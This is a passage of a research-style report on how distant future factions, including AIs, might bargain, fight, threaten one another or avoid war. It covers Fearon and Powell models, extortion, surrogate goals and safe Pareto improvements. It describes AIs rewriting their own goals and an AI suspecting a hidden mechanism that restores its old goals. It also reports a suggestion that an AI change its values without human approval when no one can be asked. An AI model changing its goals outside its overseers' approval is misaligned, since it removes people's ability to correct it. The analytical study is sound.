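Suppose faction A would win a war for everything with probability *p*, and the war would cost A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*. If both factions have linear returns, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B would rather let A have any share below *p* + *b* than fight. The bargaining range between these two figures has width *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

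The width of the range depends on how the cost compares with the prize. A war that wrecked a thousand galaxies would be worse than anything in history, but it would destroy only one part in 20 million of what is within reach. If the prize grows and the damage stays the same, the range shrinks towards a single point. Two linear factions that agree about the odds can still make a deal, but they have almost no room for error. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 61%, and B thinks A's chance is only 59% (figures worked out from the formulas above):

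| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.69 | Yes, many |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Only one split that neither rejects |
| 0.001 | 0.609 | 0.591 | No |

No deal is possible once the gap between the factions' estimates exceeds the combined cost of war. With costs of 0.1 each, they could disagree by almost 20 percentage points and still find a split. With costs of 0.001 each, the limit is 0.2 points, so a disagreement of two points is ten times too large.

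This danger is greatest for factions with linear returns. If a share *s* is instead worth √*s* to both sides, the same beliefs lead A to accept as little as 37% and B as little as 17%, even if war wastes nothing. Each would have to put its own chances of winning above 71% before no deal suited them both. If war would destroy a fixed fraction of the prize, for example because the losing side burns whatever it cannot hold, a larger prize also does not narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

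### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon lists three reasons why two sides might disagree about the odds. Leaders may believe their own propaganda. A war may be so complicated that experts with the same information reach different conclusions. Or each side may have private information, such as how good its troops are or which allies will help it. Under a strict definition of rationality, only private information can make rational agents disagree. Each side should still realise that the other knows things it does not, and both could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but often they can't do so convincingly.

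Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own largely untested army had improved. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, believing that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese could not correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the army, and showing them the plan of attack would have helped them resist it.

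War can also start when both sides agree about the odds but one does not know how willing the other is to fight. An invented example shows how this works in Fearon's model. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war would do A harm worth 5% of the prize. A thinks the harm to B is equally likely to be worth 5% or 30%. A makes one demand, and B either gives in or fights.

If A demands 55%, B gives in whether its costs are low or high. If A demands 80%, B gives in only if its costs are high. If they are low, the two fight, which is worth 50 − 5 = 45% to A. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = 62.5% to A on average, more than the 55% from the smaller demand, so A makes it despite a 50% risk of war. If war does come, both sides would have preferred any split that gave A between 45% and 55%.

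B could announce that war would do it little harm, but it would say the same if war would do it great harm, because it would keep 45% instead of 20% if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. To convince A, B has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputations on standing firm. These actions can make war more likely, because they make it harder to back down.

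In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected such warnings whether or not Russia meant them. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with a British mediation proposal. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would already have found it hard to back down.

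A faction with many rivals has a further reason to fight. If it gives in easily to one rival, the others may conclude that war would hurt it badly, and so make demands of their own. Fearon suggests that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose, as the Finns and the Chechens did against Moscow, to show that they are hard to subdue.

### What inspection can reveal

Inspection could prevent some of these wars. In the example above, suppose B can let A's inspectors check what a war would cost B, and A promises to demand only 50% if the costs are low. A low-cost B would accept inspection, because it would keep 50% instead of the 45% it could expect from fighting. A high-cost B couldn't show that its costs were low, so A would demand 80% and B would give in. There would be no war, and nobody would be worse off than without inspection.

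A weak faction may still prefer secrecy. If A had thought there was less than about a 29% chance that B's costs were high, it would have demanded only the safer 55%. A high-cost B would then keep 45% without an inspection, but only 20% if an inspection revealed its costs. Refusing inspection would normally suggest weakness, but strong factions also have good reasons to refuse, as Japan had in 1904, so a weak faction can claim the same reasons.

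Factions might get around this by giving their war plans to a neutral machine that publishes only each side's odds of winning and then erases everything it has read, though they would have to trust whoever built the machine. Even the odds might reveal too much, since a faction that learned it was weaker than it had thought would start looking for the reason.

More information can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939 and went to war because it was unwilling to satisfy them. Secrets are also a poor explanation for long wars, because after years of fighting both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

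### When one side is about to grow stronger

Factions with no secrets from each other may still be unable to trust each other's promises. In a commitment problem, both sides would like a certain deal, but it fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Powell argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems, because the sides could hold a lottery for the prize, but the loser may not accept the result.

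An advantage to striking first can create a commitment problem. Suppose two equal factions each have a 56% chance of winning if they attack first and a 44% chance if the other does, and a war destroys a tenth of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.56 × 0.9 = 50.4% of the prize to each, and no split can give both that much. Fearon compares such factions to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this often causes wars by itself, because the great powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

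Expected changes in power can cause war in a similar way. Suppose a prize worth 1 arrives every year for ever, and the winner of a war would get all of it from then on. A has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only 40% from next year onwards. Both factions have a discount factor of 0.99, meaning they value anything received next year at 0.99 times its value now. The whole series of prizes is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 today.

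Leaving aside the damage from war, A can expect 60 if it attacks now. If it waits, B can give it at most this year's whole prize, which is worth 1. From next year, B can expect 60 from a war and will accept no less, so A can get at most 40, worth 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 39.6 = 40.6 to A (calculated here using Powell's method).

A therefore attacks. B could promise A 60% of every future prize, but A knows that next year B would be strong enough to demand 60% for itself. Fearon stresses that A has reason to attack even if it does not fear a later attack by B, because it would have to accept a worse peace once B was stronger.

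If war destroyed more than about 16% of every prize, A would do better to wait. A would also wait if it were less patient:

| Discount factor | Value of all the prizes | Value to A of attacking now | Most A can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 60 | 40.6 |

This year's prize is enough for A if A is impatient and cares little about later years, but a patient A cares mainly about those years, and B can't make a believable promise about them.

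Patience can make factions more likely to fight, though many people expect the opposite. When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to behave well so that the other will too, and that reason is stronger the more they value the future. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future. But it depends on the victim of a betrayal being able to retaliate, and a faction that has lost everything in a war cannot.

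Slow shifts in power are less dangerous. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of every prize, so that attacking now is worth 54 to A. If A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40% within a year, waiting is worth at most 46.5, so A attacks. If it falls by the same amount in equal steps over 16 years, and B lets A have every prize in the meantime, A does at least as well by waiting. The more patient the factions are, the slower the shift must be. It would have to take about 160 years with a discount factor of 0.999, and about 160,000 years if the factions discounted the future by only one part in a million per year. A rising faction may therefore have good reason to slow its own rise.

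Concessions can also shift power, if what a faction gives up would be useful in a war. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Powell reports a proof that if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the factions never fight, and one of them keeps giving way even though each concession weakens it and leads to further demands. War becomes a danger when a single piece of territory changes the odds a lot. If war destroys a tenth of everything, that piece must raise the other side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points before a war is certain. Black holes that can power weapons might raise it that much, but one ordinary galaxy among billions would not.

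### Leaders who gain from war

A faction may also fight because its leaders have more to gain from war than its members do. Suppose whichever of two groups leads faction A takes 80% of what A has and leaves 20% to the other. The current leaders have a 40% chance of staying in charge if there is peace and an 80% chance if they win a war. They can therefore expect 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of A's share in peace and 68% after a victory.

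Now suppose that a war with B has even odds and would destroy a tenth of everything. It is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.68 = 30.6% of the whole prize to A's leaders. For peace to be worth as much to them, A would have to receive about 70% of the prize, but B will concede no more than 55%. The factions fight, even though A as a whole would have accepted 45%. (The numbers are invented, but the model is Powell's.)

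A's leaders and their internal rivals could both gain from peace if the rivals promised to let the leaders keep a large enough share after losing power. But that promise is hard to believe for the same reason B's was. Treating each faction as a single agent can therefore hide this failed bargain within A.

### Patience in the laboratory

Researchers have rarely been able to test whether patience causes war, because it is hard to measure how much a government values the future. In the laboratory, they can instead vary the chance that a game continues for another round.

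In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011), pairs of people divided a prize worth one point in each round. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, both lost 0.2 points and a random draw gave one of them the whole prize in that round and any later ones. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning this draw in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round onwards, so the responder was in the same position as faction A. Thirty-six participants played a version with a 30% chance of continuing after each round, and another 36 played a version with a 70% chance.

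Theory predicts that in the longer game the responder will reject any first offer, even the whole prize, and that in the shorter game the proposer will offer 73% and the responder will accept. Once the participants had some experience, responders rejected 51% of first offers in the shorter game and 63% in the longer one. The difference was only weakly significant (*p* = 0.08 on a one-tailed test). Responders nearly always rejected offers of less than half the prize. When Tingley left those offers out, the difference was clearer, with rejection rates of 45% in the shorter game and 61% in the longer one.

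The effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller. In the shorter game, where the theory predicts that responders will accept, they rejected about half of the offers, partly because proposers offered them only 63% on average. In the longer game, where it predicts that they will fight, they accepted more than a third of the offers.

Patience can also lead to war when power is not shifting, if the sides must keep paying for weapons to preserve the peace. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested a simple version of this idea with 72 students. Two players competed for 100 points per round, and each had to spend 30 points on a "standard fee" that represented weapons. If they settled, each kept 20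 points in that and every later round. If either chose conflict, a random draw decided the winner, who gained 40 points while the loser lost 30. The winner then received the full 100 points in each later round and no longer had to spend points on weapons.

The expected totals show why the length of the game matters (worked out from these rules):

| Chance of another round | Settlement, for each player | Conflict, for each player |
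|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 |

Conflict is the better choice when the chance of another round is above a third. Of the 72 participants, 39 (54%) chose conflict more often in both longer games than in the single-round game, as the theory predicts. Under a looser definition that allowed some ties, 47 (65%) fitted the prediction. The difference between the single-round game and the longer ones was highly significant. Whether the chance of another round was 50% or 75% made little difference in two of the three sessions.

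However, people sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* reports experiments in which people often avoided conflict by keeping to non-binding settlements. Their restraint is encouraging, but a faction would take a great risk by relying on similar restraint from a rival that stood to gain a galaxy.

### Deals that have to last for aeons

Distance makes promises harder to enforce. If a faction at the edge of the Virgo Supercluster began to arm in secret, observers at the centre would see nothing for 55 million years. A fleet from the centre would need at least another 55 million years to arrive, so the faction would have at least 110 million years to prepare.

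Tomasik calculates that his imagined parliament at the centre of the supercluster could complete about 10,000 rounds of negotiation, at about 100 million years each, if it had a trillion years before the expansion of space pulled the supercluster apart. The expansion might reduce that number. Within the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across, a round would take about 100,000 years. Getting anyone to act on the messages may be harder than sending them, since a chain of relay stations could carry them between galaxies.

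A penalty that arrives after 110 million years deters only a very patient faction. If a faction discounts the future by one part in 100 million per year, the penalty has about a third of the weight of an immediate one, and at one part in a million it has practically none. Patient factions are therefore the easiest to deter from a distance, but they also have the most to gain from a war that would give them a lasting advantage.

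Tomasik considers protecting inspectors by requiring each galaxy to prove at the next meeting that it left them alone, but he doubts anyone could check the proof. Mixing the factions in every galaxy is also risky, because one faction could wipe out the others in its galaxy without outsiders finding out, and a police force might arrive too late to help.

A faction also cannot be sure that its distant members will keep its values. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place must still be close together after each walks ten metres, but after 100 miles they may be far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly. People with advanced technology could also redesign their minds, and might use AI advisers with very different outlooks. Two groups of animal welfarists could leave Earth in full agreement and, a million years later, disagree about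 which minds can suffer. Each might then see the other as a rival faction, even though they count as a single party under the original treaty.

Many of these problems would be smaller if the factions reached an agreement before anyone left the solar system. At that stage, messages between them would arrive within hours, inspectors could go home to report, and no faction would control a galaxy that the others couldn't watch. But the agreement would still have to hold after power had shifted and the factions were out of each other's reach. Even if every probe carried the same compromise package, the settlers could later change it unless something stopped them.

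Contracts that nobody could break would solve many of these problems. In the example of shifting power, if war destroyed a tenth of every prize, a binding contract that gave A between 54% and 64% of every prize would be better for both A and B than a war now. Such contracts would also hold the loser of a lottery to the result. But they could do harm if a faction used them to bind itself to a threat.

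It is not clear what could enforce such a contract in a distant galaxy. A machine that enforced it would have to be stronger than any of the parties and keep its aims unchanged for billions of years. Engineers who could build such a machine could presumably also build settlers whose values did not drift, and those settlers might need less policing.

### Rewriting one's own goals

An artificial agent might be able to make its promises believable without an outside enforcer by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises Alice a reward for her help. Alice can foresee that the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has helped, so she does not help. But if the AI visibly changes its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, she can trust it, and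 the AI does better even by its original goals.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues argue that it may fail in some environments, because a more intelligent agent would see more ways to gain by changing its goals. They identify three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the agent expects the change to serve its present goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

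The rising faction B could meet the first two. If war destroys a tenth of every prize, B can expect only 36 if A attacks now. If B makes itself want A to have 55% of every prize, A has no reason to attack, and B keeps 45 out of a total of 100. B also has no reason to reverse the change later, because it would judge that decision by its new goals, and keeping the promise serves them better.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A has to be sure that the goals it can inspect are the ones that will control B's behaviour in a million years. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that has taken on its programmers' goals worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore its original goals. It searches its own code because it cannot rely on its memory. If the AI cannot be sure that no such mechanism exists, an outsider inspecting it can be even less sure. The ability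 to change goals could also weaken trust based on reputation, since a long record of honesty is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if its goals can change overnight.

Miller and colleagues suggest that if thousands of such agents compete so fiercely that any disadvantage could be fatal, each will gradually give up more of its original goals to become a more attractive partner. Eventually, nearly all of them might want almost the same things, and an AI that once cared only about paperclips would give them very little weight. The factions would then have less to fight about, but mainly because they had lost most of their original values. This outcome requires extreme competition. Factions secure in their own territory could make much smaller changes, such as adding a dislike of breaking one particular treaty, and keep the rest of their goals.

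## Threats, and how they could be made less harmful

A threat is a commitment to make things worse for another faction unless that faction gives something up. An agent that can rewrite its own goals can make its threats believable as well as its promises. For example, a faction that can make itself dislike breaking a treaty can also make itself want to punish anyone who refuses its demands.

### Threats and offers

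In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. By contrast, when Victoria offered to give to the poor if Paul stopped eating meat, Paul could refuse and be no worse off than if they had never met.

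This test is not enough for factions that care what happens everywhere. The campaigners who objected to the robotics company's painful algorithm would also have been better off without the company, but it was not threatening them, because it used the algorithm only because it worked. It would be making a threat if it had no use for the algorithm and made robots suffer only so that the campaigners would pay it to stop. So we also have to ask whether the harm would still happen if the victim did not care about it. That can be hard to find out, because a company that wanted the money would claim to need the algorithm.

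Alice could also threaten to withhold or destroy something Bob values. Forethought worries less about this, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. Suppose that carrying out a threat would use up 1 unit of Alice's resources and be as bad for Bob as losing 20. Both would then prefer any payment from Bob to Alice below 20 to the threat being carried out. Under Nash's rule, Bob would pay 9.5, which leaves each of them 10.5 better off than if Alice carried out the threat. But Alice gets this payment without creating anything of value, only by moving the disagreement point from 0 for both of them to −1 for her and −20 for him.

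### Incompatible commitments

If Bob refuses to pay, Alice loses 1 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. He can therefore ignore her unless she has already committed to it, for example by building a machine that will carry out the threat even if she changes her mind. A similar machine could hold a rising faction to a peace treaty. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the same problem for AIs that can inspect each other's decision procedures. Inspection could make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but it could also let AIs verify cooperative commitments.

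Commitments can also lead to disaster even when neither side wants to hurt the other. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but neither can immediately see what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same. They then fight, even if each would have preferred an equal split. Distant factions would have plenty of time to make this mistake, because their messages would take so long to arrive.

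Each AI could add an escape clause to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about the clause could make a high demand and rely on the first AI to back down. Each may therefore decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

### How a few carried-out threats could spoil the future

A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so the harm comes mainly from failures like the two demands for 60%. Forethought argues that even a few such failures could outweigh large gains from trade. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones. Even on a view that weighs them equally, creating something terrible might take far fewer resources than creating something equally good.

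Suppose factions use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out the worst possible threats. If each unit spent on harm is as bad as a unit spent well is good, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, only 2% less than if all resources were used well. If each unit of harm counts 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. If harm counts *w* times as much as good, the total falls below zero once threats use more than 1/(1 + *w*) of all resources. This threshold is 50% when *w* is 1, about 9% when *w* is 10 and about 0.1% when *w* is 1,000.

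The effect also depends on whether a view places a limit on how good a future can be. A view is bounded above if it does and unbounded above otherwise. Some bounded views add goods and bads together before applying the limit, so a large surplus of happiness can make up for some suffering. Others count them separately, so once the goods reach their limit, no further happiness can make up for any suffering.

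The table, calculated for this report, shows the difference. It assumes that bounded views reach their limit once 0.1% of all resources are used well. As before, factions use 99% of resources well and 1% for harm. The best possible future on each view is worth 1.

| Moral view | Harm counts the same as good | Harm counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Bounded above, goods and bads added together | 1 | −10 |
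| Bounded above and equally bounded below, counted separately | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded above but not below, counted separately | −9 | −999 |

People with bounded views are easy to satisfy, but if they count goods and bads separately, they are also very vulnerable to threats, because nothing can compensate them for the harm.

Forethought thinks a mostly great future is likely only on the second view in the table, and only if harm does not count for much more than good. The figure of 0.98 for unbounded views is based on the assumption that the other 99% of resources are used in exactly the way that is best on that view. Forethought is less optimistic than this, because people with an unbounded view may control only a small share of resources and gain little from trade.

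Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing.

Nobody knows whether carried-out threats would use up 1% of resources or a billionth. Forethought says that it has not studied threats closely and that very little has been published about them. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists even basic questions as open, such as which game-theoretic models fit threats best. Researchers are reluctant to share their work widely because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely, but this means that outsiders cannot check the conclusions of any private research. The argument shows that a small amount of carried-out threats could matter enormously on some views, but it does not show that even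 that small amount is likely.

### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is a policy of never giving in. If Alice knows that Bob will refuse, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But she has to be almost certain that he will. Suppose she demands 10 units. She gains 10 if he gives in and loses 1 if she has to carry out the threat, so threatening him is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he will give in is more than about 9%. If she loses only 0.1 by carrying out the threat, a chance of about 1% is enough. If Bob is committed to refusing and Alice wrongly doubts it, he suffers the full harm.

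Threateners might also punish the policy of never giving in. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that they lose out when a target commits to this policy, so they may want to discourage others from adopting it. He does not think this rules out such policies. But Bob would also need to tell a threat from a hard bargain. If he treats any demand for more than half as extortion and Alice sincerely thinks she deserves 60%, their commitments are again incompatible.

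Factions could also outlaw threats. Existing legal systems punish extortion and recognise that people may sign contracts under duress. But Forethought points out that these systems still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to decide objectively which threats to outlaw. Blackmail laws usually require a threat of harm to the victim, whereas Alice threatens Bob only through animals he cares about. The law offers even less protection against threats to withhold something good.

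A universal ban on acts such as torture would rule out some of the worst threats, but not threats of harms that only one faction cares about. Forethought also doubts that every faction would agree to a law that reliably prevented threats, or that such a law would last. A faction that expected to gain from extortion would have a reason to vote against the law.

According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, factions could make threats less effective by hiding their values, because a threatener would not know what to target. But secrecy would hamper trade, since each partner needs to know what the other wants. Shared values would also help, because a threatener who cared even slightly about animals, for example, would have more reason not to mistreat them.

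### A decoy for threats

Baumann proposes redirecting threats towards something harmless by adopting what he calls a surrogate goal. He imagines someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and who therefore faces death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the plan works, an extortionist will threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless ball of metal.

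She may still pay, so a surrogate goal does not stop extortion. To see what it does achieve, suppose Bob adopts one and gives in to nine threats out of ten, whichever goal they target. Suppose also that making the sphere costs Alice 0.9 instead of 1 (figures invented for illustration):

| Target of the threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss, by his original goals |
|---|---|---|
| The animals | 8.90 | 11 |
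| The sphere | 8.91 | 9 |

Alice prefers to threaten the sphere because that threat takes slightly fewer resources, and Bob avoids the harm to the animals that would otherwise occur one time in ten. His loss of 9 comes entirely from the resources he hands over.

Bob has to be willing to give up about as much to prevent the sphere as he was to protect the animals. If he is less willing, Alice will go back to threatening the animals, and if he is more willing, he makes extortion more profitable. Baumann identifies private information as a major obstacle to getting this right in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Bob may not know how many resources each threat would take Alice, and the amounts may change as mining technology improves.

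The decoy must also be something that rarely occurs by itself, or Bob would waste effort preventing it when nobody was threatening him. It must also be separate from what he really values. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate goal for someone who fears death, because a death threat would target both goals. Baumann suggests caring about the size of the sphere, so that an extortionist who wants to make a stronger threat can make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

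Alice also has to believe that Bob's goals have changed. Once they have, Bob has a reason to hide the change, because he now really does not want anyone to threaten him with spheres. He can therefore announce the change more easily before making it. He may also want to delete the new goal or protect it with a second decoy, so he would have to commit to keeping it.

Surrogate goals are even harder to use when there are many potential targets. A death threat against one person may frighten her whole family. If she and her relatives have each adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to make the sphere she wants to prevent frightens only her, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. The family would need to coordinate their surrogate goals, and each member might be tempted to choose one that attracted fewer threats.

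### Settling a dispute without the war

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, applied a similar idea to two sides that both make demands. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. If only one country arms, it gains 5 and the other loses 5, so both representatives will choose to arm. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

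The countries can instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. For example, each country could pay its representative according to the third column of this table, where the first number in each pair is the first country's payoff.

| What the representatives choose | With armies | What they are told to count, without armies | What the countries get, without armies |
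|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. The countries then get the same result as before in three of the four cases, and in the fourth each gets 1 instead of −3. Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do, because neither can end up worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

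The average gain depends on how often the demands would have clashed. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16. Each country then gets 0.75 on average with armies and 1 without them (calculated from the table).

Agreeing to disarm would also prevent the war. Without armies or special instructions, each country does better by demanding the desert, whatever the other does, so both demand it and get 1 each. But a country that is sure its rival will back down expects to get 2 by sending its army, so it would refuse to disarm. With the special instructions, it still gets 2 if it is right about its rival.

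Each country must make its instructions depend on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. The argument also assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. These assumptions are mild if a representative cares only about the payment, but less safe if the representative also cares about the country and knows that a clash would now be harmless.

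The original method requires a harmless version of the conflict, which does not always exist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this requirement for the game of Chicken, in which each side can dare or swerve. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, each gets −9.

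The two sides agree never to crash. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. If both have written "dare", they play out a harmless outcome worth 6 in total but pay 24 to an outsider. With suitable payments between them, each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash, so they have the same reasons for caution. The outsider pays in advance for the chance of receiving the 24. If each side dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so that chance is worth 24/36, or 0.67. Selling it at this price raises the players' average total from 5.33 to 6.

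This would be difficult if the factions together controlled the whole universe, because there might be no outsider to pay. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that two groups with separate disputes could swap such promises instead. They also tested other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available much more often and increased the gains, but it also tended to make agreement on which improvement to use harder.

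### Whether factions would agree to it

A change that makes everyone better off may still fail if it encourages people to bargain harder. A faction that no longer fears war may demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three worries: a rival may take part in the arrangement but become more aggressive, it may become more aggressive and refuse to take part, or the two sides may insist on different improvements and end up with a new bargaining problem.

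*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that add a clause to their bargaining strategies. For example, one AI might demand 50% of the control over a successor, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Each keeps its demand but adds that, if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash, they will compete for control without doomsday devices. They could even accept the result of a simulated war.

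DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent prefers to use the same improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the conditions are demanding. The agents choose their commitments independently, and each can check how the other would have behaved in response to different commitments. They also need suitable beliefs about rivals that refuse to take part, including that those rivals will not bargain harder against agents that take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the first condition may not be essential, but has not yet fully checked this.

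It is also unclear what a faction must promise about its demands. It could promise to demand the same share whether or not its rival takes part. But suppose it expects the rival to take part, and the prospect of a less harmful conflict leads it to demand 60% in either case. It would have demanded only 50% if it had known the rival would refuse. It has kept its promise, but if the rival does refuse, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. Researchers have not settled whether rivals would insist on a stronger promise that rules this out.

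If factions would demand more because a decoy will bear the harm of threats, they might have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. A faction that already cares about its decoy has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it will mind if a rival carries out a threat against the decoy. If it sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, it can set them higher, knowing that the decoy will bear the harm.

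The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but it worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot ask anyone.

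## How racing and arming use up the prize

Safe Pareto improvements can make a conflict less destructive, but the factions may already have spent a great deal preparing for it before it starts. Even if they never fight, they can lose much of what they hoped to divide, because each has to keep up with the others.

### Burning half the prize

Economists model this as a contest, in which each faction's chance of winning depends on how much it spends relative to the others. In the simplest version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, a faction's chance equals its share of total spending, and no faction gets back what it spent.

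Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, that faction can expect to gain *Vx*/*X* − *x*. One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it keeps spending until this falls to 1. Because the rivals are equal, *X* = *nx*, and solving for *x* gives *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, and each can expect *V*/*n* − *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² = *V*/*n*². For a prize worth 100:

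| Equal rivals | Total spending | Expected gain for each | Even split without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 11 | 33 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Two rivals would do better if they agreed to spend 5 each instead of 25. The odds would still be even, and each would have an expected gain of 45. But if one of them kept to 5, the other would do best by spending about 17, which would give it a 78% chance of winning and an expected gain of 60.

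Two linear factions that never fight, but divide the prize in proportion to their weapons, also waste half of it on weapons. The formula is the same, except that a share of the prize takes the place of a chance of winning it.

Factions that hate each other's plans have more reason to spend. In the earlier model, a faction loses *k* for every unit its rival uses, so winning rather than losing is worth (1 + *k*)*V* to it. When *k* is 1, two such rivals together spend the full value of the prize.

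The waste also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives results for contests in which a faction's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power τ. If a faction spends twice as much as its only rival, it is twice as likely as that rival to win when τ is 1 and four times as likely when τ is 2. Two equal rivals use up a quarter of the prize when τ is 0.5, half when τ is 1, and all of it when τ is 2 or more.

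In Tullock's version of the contest, competitors waste the same fraction of the prize whatever its size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a different contest, in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and luck plays a different role. There the wasted fraction rises in proportion to the prize, so with a large enough prize the competitors' total costs exceed its value. Some of them would probably drop out before that point.

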